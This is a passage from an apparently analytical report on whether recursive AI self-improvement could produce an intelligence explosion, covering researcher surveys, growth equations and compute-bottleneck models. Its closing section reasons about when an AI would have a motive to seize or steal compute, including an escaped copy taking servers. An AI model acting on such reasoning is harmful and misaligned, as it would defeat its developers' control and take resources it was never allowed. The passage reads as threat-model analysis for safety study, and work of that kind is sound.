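Critics have made a similar objection to the AI Impacts surveys. Of the people AI Impacts contacted, 15% took part in 2023 and 10% in December 2024. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had not opened the survey and would have answered differently. Others suspect that the organisers' links to the AI safety movement, or the questions about extinction, push people towards alarming answers.

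AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies to both objections. The organisers wrote to everyone who had published at six leading venues and whose address they could find, offered payment ($50 in 2023), and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, whereas many would have stopped partway if the questions about extinction had put them off. The organisers also looked separately at people who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median probability these people gave for extinction or permanent loss of human power was 5%, the same as for everyone else.

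That last check is a good answer to the worry about campaigners, since people who have barely thought about a topic are unlikely to be campaigning on it. But it covers extinction, not the intelligence explosion, where the bias could run the other way. In 2023, people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading companies were probably under-represented in the 2024 round as well, because their employers publish less and less at the venues that supply the addresses. If these staff are more likely to believe in an explosion, as the interviews suggest, the surveys understate how many researchers do.

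In a 2025 survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, led from University College London by Cian O'Donovan and colleagues, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. AI Impacts, which has an interest in defending its own survey, points out that the response rate was 4% and that the organisers apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. But this result and the results on extinction could both be right, because someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about misinformation. Similarly, few members of the public named AI when Rethink Priorities asked an open question about causes of extinction.

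Wording may be a bigger problem than selection. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Those who first saw example odds for very unlikely events gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those who did not. The effect may be smaller for AI researchers, who know the subject and are more used to numbers.

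### Forecasts with dates

The dates researchers give for advanced AI also depend heavily on the definition. The table below adds two forecasts from outside the AI Impacts series. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes the first, an expert poll from 2012–13. The second comes from Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts.

| What has to be possible | Year with a 50% chance | Who answered, and when | Source |
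|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | About 2040–2050 | Experts, 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom |
| Machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 | AI researchers, October 2023 | Grace and colleagues |
| The same | 2042 | AI researchers, December 2024 | Portfolio |
| Machines able to take over every occupation | 2116 | AI researchers, October 2023 | Grace and colleagues |
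| The same | 2098 | AI researchers, December 2024 | Portfolio |
| Artificial general intelligence | 2031 | Metaculus users, 2025 | Grace and colleagues |

The researchers' forecasts for when machines could do every task and when they could do every job were 69 years apart in 2023 and 56 years apart in 2024. Machines that could do every task ought to be able to do every job, because jobs are made of tasks, and Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts differ. A smaller change in how the question was asked also affected the forecasts. When respondents named the year in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50%, their answers put it 17 years away, compared with 34 years when others gave the chance for fixed years.

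*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a pattern, based on limited data, in which forecasters place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The AI Impacts surveys have not followed that pattern. The date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in December 2024. The last two figures fall within the 15-to-25-year range, so later surveys will show whether the date keeps getting closer or starts moving further away.

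Nobody has a track record of forecasting an event that has happened at most once, but the Forecasting Research Institute can check experts' forecasts on smaller questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's monthly surveys, which collect numerical forecasts from computer scientists, economists, other experts and the public. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports one large error. The median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

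The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. If experts make the same mistake about AI research, their dates for automating it are too late. But a forecaster could be years off about a programming test and still be about right about AI research, because the test has clear right answers, while research also depends on choosing which questions are worth testing.

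In answer to a question about "rapid" AI progress by 2030, the panel's experts predicted, on average, that 23% of the panel's members would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now explains this, after a reader's criticism, because the figure is easy to misread as a 23% chance of rapid progress. An expert who was certain that 23% would choose the rapid scenario and everyone else a slower one would answer 23%, while seeing almost no chance that a majority would choose rapid progress.

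Superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, have tended to be less worried about AI than AI experts are. In a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues, 88 superforecasters gave a median 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the AI experts gave 3%. Those forecasts came before most of the recent progress in AI, and people who are good at forecasting elections or wars may not be as good at forecasting an unprecedented event.

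The most recent survey has the weakest design. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers, including papers without peer review, between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, they answered as follows when asked about recursive self-improvement:

- 26% thought it already existed.
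- 21% expected it within two years.
- 35% expected it in three to 25 years.
- 3% thought it would never happen.

These answers look far bolder than those in the AI Impacts surveys, but the definition used here is much easier to meet. It requires only that a system contribute to a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. Progress need not speed up, let alone become ten times faster. The sample is also so small that chance alone could move the 26% by more than eight points. In the same survey, 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible.

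Nearly 40% of them wanted to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on what is probably the same survey that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. In December 2024, 34% of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey said slower progress would make them most optimistic, and another 34% said faster progress would. Opinion may have shifted after the incidents of 2026, but the two surveys' samples and questions differ too much to show whether it did.

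### How researchers compare with the public

The most comparable survey questions put to AI researchers and the public are about human extinction within a hundred years. In 2023, 21% of British adults put the chance that AI would cause it at 10% or more. Among AI researchers, 41% gave a chance that high, but their question also counted a permanent and severe loss of human power. Some of the gap may come from people who expect humans to lose power to AI but survive.

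Both the public and AI researchers seem doubtful about a fast takeoff. Few Americans in the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey expected expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI, and the median researcher gave a 10% chance of vastly superhuman machines within two years of high-level machine intelligence. The questions assume different starting points, so the agreement is only rough. The public generally expects slower progress than the experts do. Portfolio reports that this was true of 71% of the forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, and the public expected 10%.

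Experts are also more optimistic about AI than the public is. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of researchers thought that people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. That seems to conflict with another result from the same survey, in which 58% of participants gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

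The public and researcher survey questions on self-improvement and hacking are too different to compare. Americans were asked whether the possibility of systems improving beyond human intervention was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, and 64% said it was, whereas AI Impacts asked researchers whether an argument about self-improvement was correct. AI Impacts has no result comparable to the 73% of Americans who saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems.

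## How self-improvement could accelerate, and why it might not

A researcher can expect AI to take over AI research entirely and still doubt that the gains would compound into an intelligence explosion. Economists and philosophers have expressed the question of whether they would as an equation, which gives an exact condition for progress to keep accelerating. The equation also shows that progress can be slow even while it accelerates.

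### The premise missing from Good's argument

Good expected an explosion once a machine could design better machines than people can. But even if every machine could design a better one, the explosion might not happen. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, which designs one that is 2.5% better, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

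To rule this out, the argument must also assume that each improvement helps with the next one more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas hinders it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of Good, and adds that progress might not accelerate even if an AI could do all the research.

### The growth equation

The missing premise has a standard mathematical form. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, derives it from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Ord's version, A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work an AI does with a given amount of compute. If A doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers.

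Jones's equation gives the speed at which researchers improve a technology:

rate of change of A = δ × L<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β</sup>

L is the amount of research labour and δ (delta) is its basic productivity. The two other Greek letters describe two ways in which research gets less productive:

- **λ (lambda)** measures how much extra progress comes from adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. It is usually lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, doubling progress takes four times as many researchers.
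- **β (beta)** measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, then by the time A has quadrupled, the same researchers achieve only half the percentage improvement per year that they did at the start.

With a fixed number of human researchers, progress in this equation slows down. But once AI does the research, the amount of labour depends on the technology itself. It equals the available compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

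L = C × A

Putting C × A in place of L gives A a second role in the equation, because better software now supplies more researchers:

rate of change of A = δ × C<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

If compute stays fixed, δ × C<sup>λ</sup> is just a constant, k. The equation becomes

rate of change of A = k × A<sup>r</sup>, where r = 1 + λ − β

The growth exponent, r, is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. This condition is the premise missing from Good's argument. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5 and A quadruples. The AI workforce also quadruples, which doubles progress, but new ideas become harder to find, which halves it again. The two effects cancel, so r is 1.

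When r is below 1, A keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. When r equals 1, the percentage rate stays the same, which is exponential growth. When r is above 1, the percentage rate keeps rising, and in the model A becomes infinite on a particular date. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. Supporters of such models usually think growth could follow the curve for a while, perhaps a long way up, before some limit slows it.

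The equation describes growth in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence, so Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since an AI could also spend some of its effort on becoming more intelligent.

### Accelerating growth can be slow

Much depends on r, though the difference it makes can take a long time to appear. For example, suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year.

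| Time | A if r = 0.8 | A if r = 1 | A if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 5 years | 7.6 | 12.2 | 32 |
| 9 years | 24.8 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 10 years | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After one year, no realistic measurement could distinguish the three cases. Even in the explosive case, A takes more than fifteen months to double at first and still takes nearly eight months after five years, so growth would look like a fast takeoff only near the end.

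The constant k matters as much as the exponent. If k were 0.05, the case with r = 1.2 would take a century to diverge, and A would rise by only 29% in the first five years. With r = 0.8 and k = 5, A would grow 32-fold in a single year, although its percentage growth rate would fall throughout. Fast progress therefore neither requires nor follows from a value of r above 1.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model that resembles those used for epidemics. An infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case. In Burtsev's model, self-improvement amplifies itself if a small gain in research ability leads to a larger gain in the next round, after allowing for research becoming harder. Extra money, staff or chips can speed up progress without changing the ratio of each gain to the previous one. That ratio can also pass 1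 before anyone notices an acceleration.

### The time each round takes

The growth equation assumes that every improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, somebody or something has to find the improvement, test it and build it into a working system before it can help. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time".

If the generation time has a minimum, A cannot become infinite in finite time, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. If improvements take effect only once a year in the explosive case above, with r = 1.2, A reaches about 10 after five years instead of 32, and about 370 after ten years instead of infinity. Its percentage growth rate still rises every year.

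Infinite growth by a finite date requires infinitely many rounds of improvement before that date, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero. Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. If AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers, and then think twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so all the doublings fit into four years.

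The generation time also has to shrink quickly enough. If the rounds took one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time would still grow without limit. Ord proves that the size of each improvement matters little. A can become infinite in a finite time even if every round adds the same small amount, as long as the rounds shorten fast enough.

He thinks it very unlikely that they would. Changing the software tools around a model can take seconds, but this is a small part of what makes AI better, and the gains would probably soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Designing a better way to train models takes months. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

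Ord thinks AI progress could plausibly go through several phases. At first, it would be exponential, at a rate set by human researchers. As AI takes over the research, rounds of improvement would get shorter and growth would accelerate. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again, at a much higher rate, and eventually level off as the remaining improvements run out. Burtsev also finds that the length of the development cycle limits the speed. If each gain leads to one 1.5 times as large in the next round and a round takes six months, the gains can't grow by more than about 2.25 times a year, however much research is done in each round.

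This makes it harder for AI to improve as fast as it does in the popular story, but it doesn't make self-improvement safe. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, the world would still get a decade of AI progress every year.

An explosion would also be hard to recognise. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, it would never reach infinity in a finite time if that pattern continued, though many people would conclude that it was going to. Whether growth diverges depends on how AI ability and its growth are related over the whole future, so a few months of measurements cannot show whether it will. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the rounds of self-improvement were getting shorter.

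### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham, an economist at METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, and eight colleagues have tried to calculate the strength of the loop from existing data. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. Their measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. The calculation follows a one-point gain on that index round the loop:

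1. A model that scores one point higher raises the amount of effective research effort by about 9%.
2. That extra effort eventually raises the efficiency of AI algorithms by about 9% as well. In the past, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so the calculation treats them as rising together.
3. A 9% rise in efficiency adds a little over half a point to the score of future models.

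One point therefore produces about another half a point, which produces about a quarter, and so on. The loop roughly doubles the effect of progress from other sources, such as more chips, but it would not keep accelerating on its own unless one extra point raised research effort by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening.

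The figure of 9% per point is rough. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers were very likely overestimating. Faster engineers also speed up only part of the research, because experiments need computing power too. Both points suggest that the true figure is below 9%.

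Other uncertainties could reverse the result. The 9% is an average over sixteen points, and recent points have probably helped more than early ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold.

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at small scale, to tenfold a year, for the whole process of building a model. Using the tenfold figure instead of threefold, with everything else unchanged, would lower the threshold to about 7%, and today's loop would already pass it. Using 1.5-fold would raise it to about 42%. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the loop is below the threshold today. It is useful mainly because it identifies what companies would have to measure, such as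 how much research effort a better model adds.

### Forethought's more explosive estimates

Researchers at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, are known for higher estimates. In a 2025 paper, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that once AI had taken over AI research completely, better software alone would be about 60% likely to produce more than three years' worth of AI progress in less than one year, and about 20% likely to produce more than ten years' worth in that time. Both figures are judgements based on a model with very uncertain inputs.

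Forethought also uses the letter r, but defines it as the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. In Jones's notation this is λ divided by β, whereas Ord's r is 1 + λ − β. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, but their values usually differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, Forethought's r is 1.2 and Ord's is 1.1. Using Forethought's 1.2, which is about Davidson and Houlden's central estimate, in the worked example above would make growth look more explosive than the estimate implies.

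Forethought disagrees with Cunningham and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. The second step of the METR calculation uses the same ratio as Forethought's r and sets it at 1, close to Forethought's 1.2. The loop is weak today in the METR calculation mostly because AI still supplies only part of the research effort. If AI supplied all of it, and doubling the software's efficiency doubled that effort, the METR figures would put the loop almost exactly on the threshold between accelerating and slowing progress, so a small error in either direction would change the outcome.

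Forecasters have been more cautious about the near future. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 on the growth of effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software. The median expert gave a 20% chance that this growth would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. These estimates include the possibility that AI won't have automated research by then, whereas Davidson and Houlden assumed it had.

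### Diminishing returns in other fields

Thorstad, the philosopher who rejects the singularity hypothesis, argues that ideas get harder to find in almost every field. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold. Replacing human researchers with AI doesn't remove the problem, because any sensible researcher makes the easy discoveries first. Even a small decline in returns from each round of self-improvement adds up over the many rounds needed to get far beyond human intelligence.

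The reply is that the growth equation already includes diminishing returns, as β, and that they prevent acceleration only if they outweigh the growth in AI labour. Thorstad's own example of chips shows how large that growth could be. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. If chips had done their own research, in proportion to their number of transistors, the supply of research would have grown far more than its difficulty, which rose eighteenfold.

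This reply shows that diminishing returns and acceleration are compatible, but not that AI software will behave like chips. The estimates for software are much closer to the threshold than those for chips.

Thorstad also questions the assumption that ability grows in line with the underlying technology. Researchers who studied chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence behaves the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would need even faster growth in everything that produces it.

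Ord's paper gives a good partial answer to this, because the result depends on the scale. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. But finding a scale on which progress looks exponential doesn't prove that AI progress will accelerate. Whether self-improvement accelerates depends on how much research a better AI gets done, and chess ratings are little help in estimating that.

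Thorstad makes a stronger case when he criticizes the positive arguments for an intelligence explosion. David Chalmers assumed that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than the average person, helped to create the computer, while the average person created nothing comparable. As Thorstad says, this one example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the pattern would last through many rounds of improvement.

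Nick Bostrom presented a model in which AI doubles in intelligence in 7.5 months and becomes infinitely intelligent after 18 months. The model assumes that constant research effort keeps doubling the capacity of AI systems, which amounts to setting β at zero. Bostrom based this assumption on the steady improvement of computer chips, but the effort behind that improvement rose eighteenfold.

Growth can also follow an explosive curve for a long time and then slow down. In 1960, a well-known paper fitted such a curve to the world's population and projected that the population would become infinite by 2026. Instead, it is now a little over eight billion and its growth is slowing.

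Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI will become many times more intelligent than people, and he is right that this claim needs much stronger evidence than its defenders have given. A smaller acceleration would take less evidence to establish and could still be dangerous. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to recent philosophical criticism, accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but defends the more modest view that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

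### One project or the whole field

Hanson doubts that an explosion could happen within one AI project, leaving everyone else behind. He accepts that AI could speed up growth enormously, and has suggested that the world economy might one day double in weeks or months.

In its strongest form, his argument is that ability consists of very many separate tools, skills and pieces of knowledge. Most innovations improve only a few of these, and every company invents only a small share of what it uses and buys or copies the rest. An AI working on its own improvement would compete with the combined research of all other developers, who would have AI researchers too. To get far ahead, it would need to make progress faster than all of them together and keep its discoveries to itself.

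Yudkowsky replied that a better general design can be worth more than any number of separate tools. Human brains are not very different from those of other apes, but the differences gave people science and technology, which no group of chimpanzees could have produced. Developments since their debate partly support both men. Companies have trained single general models on a great deal of data and found that they gained a wide range of abilities, which fits Yudkowsky's view. But several companies have repeatedly built models of similar ability within months of one another, as Hanson would expect.

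Even if Hanson is right, progress could accelerate across the whole field. Burtsev shows that a group of developers can together pass the threshold for self-amplification when none of them would pass it alone, because one developer's improvement makes the others more productive and some of the benefit later returns to that developer. Hanson's argument therefore counts against a single AI suddenly overpowering the world, but much less against the software loop. It would also be somewhat weaker if companies kept their best research models to themselves, as half of the researchers who discussed the question with Field and colleagues expected.

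### Limits outside the AI

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, raised a more fundamental objection in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that solving problems takes more than a brain. People also depend on language, education, tools, experiments and the work of earlier generations, and a person with an exceptional brain but none of these would achieve little. An AI that improved only its own "brain" would likewise soon be limited by its surroundings.

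Chollet also pointed out that science is already a self-improving system, since discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which lead to more discoveries. Yet in his judgement scientific progress has stayed roughly steady, even though the number of scientists and the money they spend have grown exponentially.

The usual reply to his first point is that an AI's surroundings could improve too. Thousands of copies could write software, build tools and teach one another, much as human societies have done but faster. The reply to his second is that scientific discoveries have never fully increased the capacity to do more science. A discovery in physics doesn't create more physicists, or physicists who think faster, whereas more efficient AI software immediately lets the same chips run more AI researchers. The history of science is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it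 can't show what happens when each idea also adds to the workforce.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* broadens Chollet's second point, arguing that in billions of years no self-reinforcing process on Earth has escaped all limits. This is a good reason to expect AI to reach a limit too. But growth can go far before it reaches a limit, as when bacteria in a dish multiply many millions of times over before running out of food. The important question for people is how far AI could get before it stopped.

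Chollet's first point holds up better, because some improvements depend on things that more AI labour can't quickly supply, such as computing power for experiments and real-world data for some skills. Other improvements are hard to judge. An AI can try thousands of changes to a program and measure which one runs fastest, but it has no equally quick test of whether a new research direction is promising. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI is more likely to accelerate first in a narrow range of work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Ord similarly doubts that even unlimited computing efficiency would make current kinds of AI good at tasks with no clear way to score the results.

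Uneven progress of this kind can end an acceleration even if AI researchers work extremely fast. Suppose that building a better model takes two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. The other still uses as much compute as before, so the total cannot fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress speeds up while AI improves the first process, then stalls unless AI learns to improve the second.

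## Whether hardware, data and experiments hold self-improvement back

The simplest form of the growth equation includes only research labour and the difficulty of finding ideas. AI research also needs experiments, which use compute, because nobody can reliably predict whether a new training method will improve a large model. A company with a million AI researchers could still make slow progress if most of them were waiting for chips.

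Such an imbalance is likely once AI can do the research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI agents used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if an expert-level AI took no more computing power to run than today's systems. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, so even the low estimate would multiply their labour hundreds of times. The number of chips would stay the same, and the experiments would have to share them with the AI researchers.

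### How easily labour replaces compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add experiments to the growth equation. In the notation used earlier, their version is

rate of change of A = δ × F<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β</sup>

where F is research effort, which combines labour and compute:

F = [γ × C<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1−γ) × L<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

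L is the research labour of people and AI together. C now means the compute available for experiments, and γ (gamma) is its weight. The important number is σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for example by designing better experiments so that they need to run fewer. If σ is below 1, scarce compute limits what extra researchers can achieve.

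With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, the formula becomes

F = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/C)

If labour (L) and compute (C) are both 1, effort (F) is 1. Raising L to 100 lifts F only to 1.98, and no amount of labour can lift it above 2 while C is 1, because the term 0.5/C doesn't change. If C then doubles, F rises to 3.92.

Other values of σ give very different results with the same inputs:

| Elasticity (σ) | F with L = 100, C = 1 | F with L = 100, C = 2 | Gain from doubling C | Ceiling on F with C = 1 |
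|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 3.92 | 98% | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 14.1 | 41% | None |
| 2 | 30.3 | 32.6 | 8% | None |

Whitfill and Wu work out the conditions for an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware in each case. If σ is above 1, λ has to be larger than β, which is the familiar condition. If σ is 1 and the weights are equal, λ has to be more than twice β. If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. They consider this implausible because human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

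One estimate of σ comes from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their resources between labour and compute from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If pay doubled relative to the price of compute, companies would use four times as much research compute per employee if σ were 2, but only 41% more if it were 0.5. The 27 yearly observations gave an estimate of 2.58, so labour appeared to replace compute easily.

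A second version of the model gave the opposite answer. A method that helps a small AI model may fail on a large one, so researchers may need experiments close in size to the company's biggest AI models. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced research compute with the number of such experiments it could run. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

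Both estimates come from the same spending records. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute while its price fell, which suggests that they were using it in place of people. But their biggest models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share on these experiments even as they got more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

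Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the data can't show how companies respond when that number changes. The first version is sensitive to how they calculate the price of compute, and one alternative calculation lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the results of this check qualitatively similar, but in their own model the two numbers fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

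### The case against a low ceiling

Tom Davidson replies to the compute objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He uses the same kind of formula with equal weights to calculate how much faster progress could become with unlimited labour and fixed compute. If σ is 0.5, the pace could at most double. If it is about 0.7, a published estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, the limit is roughly sixfold. The limit rises to 32-fold at 0.83 and more than a thousandfold at 0.91. Compute could therefore eventually limit progress but still allow an enormous acceleration first.

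Davidson finds a limit below tenfold implausible for AI research. Unlimited brilliant researchers could run smaller experiments, stop the unpromising ones early and speed up every part of the software, whereas a washing-machine factory offers few savings of this kind. He has several reasons for distrusting estimates from other industries:

- The studies usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, while self-improvement could change it many thousandfold.
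- They measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones.
- Companies replace one input with another more easily when they have years to reorganise, and AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. A sceptic can object that only near-frontier experiments count, and that these need more compute as models grow. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the past decade, even though the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute and the world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments.

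Later evidence weakens that last reply. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without some of the main innovations and found that together these made training less than 10 times more efficient. Published estimates for other innovations added less than another factor of 10, so at small scale the researchers could explain a gain of less than 100 times.

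Much of the rest seems to come from innovations that help large models more than small ones. The most important was the transformer, the network design behind current language models, which replaced the older LSTM. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a higher one. When they extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

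If this is right, much of what looked like progress in algorithms depended on growing compute, and progress could slow once compute stopped growing. This is a long extrapolation, though, because the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million weights. A developer with a fixed but very large stock of chips could still benefit from new ideas that work only at large scale, but it would miss the gains that each increase in hardware used to bring.

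It is hard to separate the two causes using past data, because they rose together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They think an explosion on fixed hardware is probably impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. If they could learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many on the same hardware. A one-off improvement would raise the limit on progress but not remove it, while an AI that kept getting better at extrapolating from small experiments could keep raising it.

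Some forecasts assume the answer. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experimental compute as the only driver of algorithmic progress, which rules out an explosion through software alone. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, leaves out experimental compute and counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. His simulations produced an explosion in 49% of cases, a figure he warns is not a probability. Adding a limit on experiments could only lower it. Davidson tentatively gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year despite compute bottlenecks and without new hardware. That is a high chance for such an extreme event, but the estimate depends heavily on informal judgements about what unlimited researchers could do.

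### Why scarce compute could be a motive for theft

In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is well below 1, an AI with plenty of labour gains almost nothing from more labour and a great deal from more compute. They don't discuss theft, but the same bottleneck that weakens the software loop would give an AI that wanted faster progress a reason to seize more compute.

If σ is well above 1, the AI has less need to take more computing power. Extra machines would still be useful because they could run more AI researchers. With σ at 2, raising labour from 100 to 200 increases research effort by 89%. But doubling the software's efficiency would provide the same extra labour on the chips the developer already owned, with no risk of getting caught.

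The strength of the motive also depends on how much hardware the AI already has. With σ at 0.5 and abundant labour, 1% more compute raises research effort by about 1%. To double its research speed, an AI inside a leading company would have to seize roughly as much hardware as the company uses for experiments. An escaped copy on a single server could double its compute by taking one more server, but it would still have far too little to build a better model.

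Hacked servers are also poorly suited to the experiments most likely to be the bottleneck. A near-frontier experiment needs many chips that exchange data quickly, which machines scattered across the internet can't easily do. They are better at running separate copies of a model or many small experiments. But if small experiments were enough to make progress, compute would be less of a bottleneck. Seizing servers would therefore help self-improvement most if progress needed more small experiments than the developer's own chips could run. That is possible, but it is a much more specific condition than a general shortage of compute.

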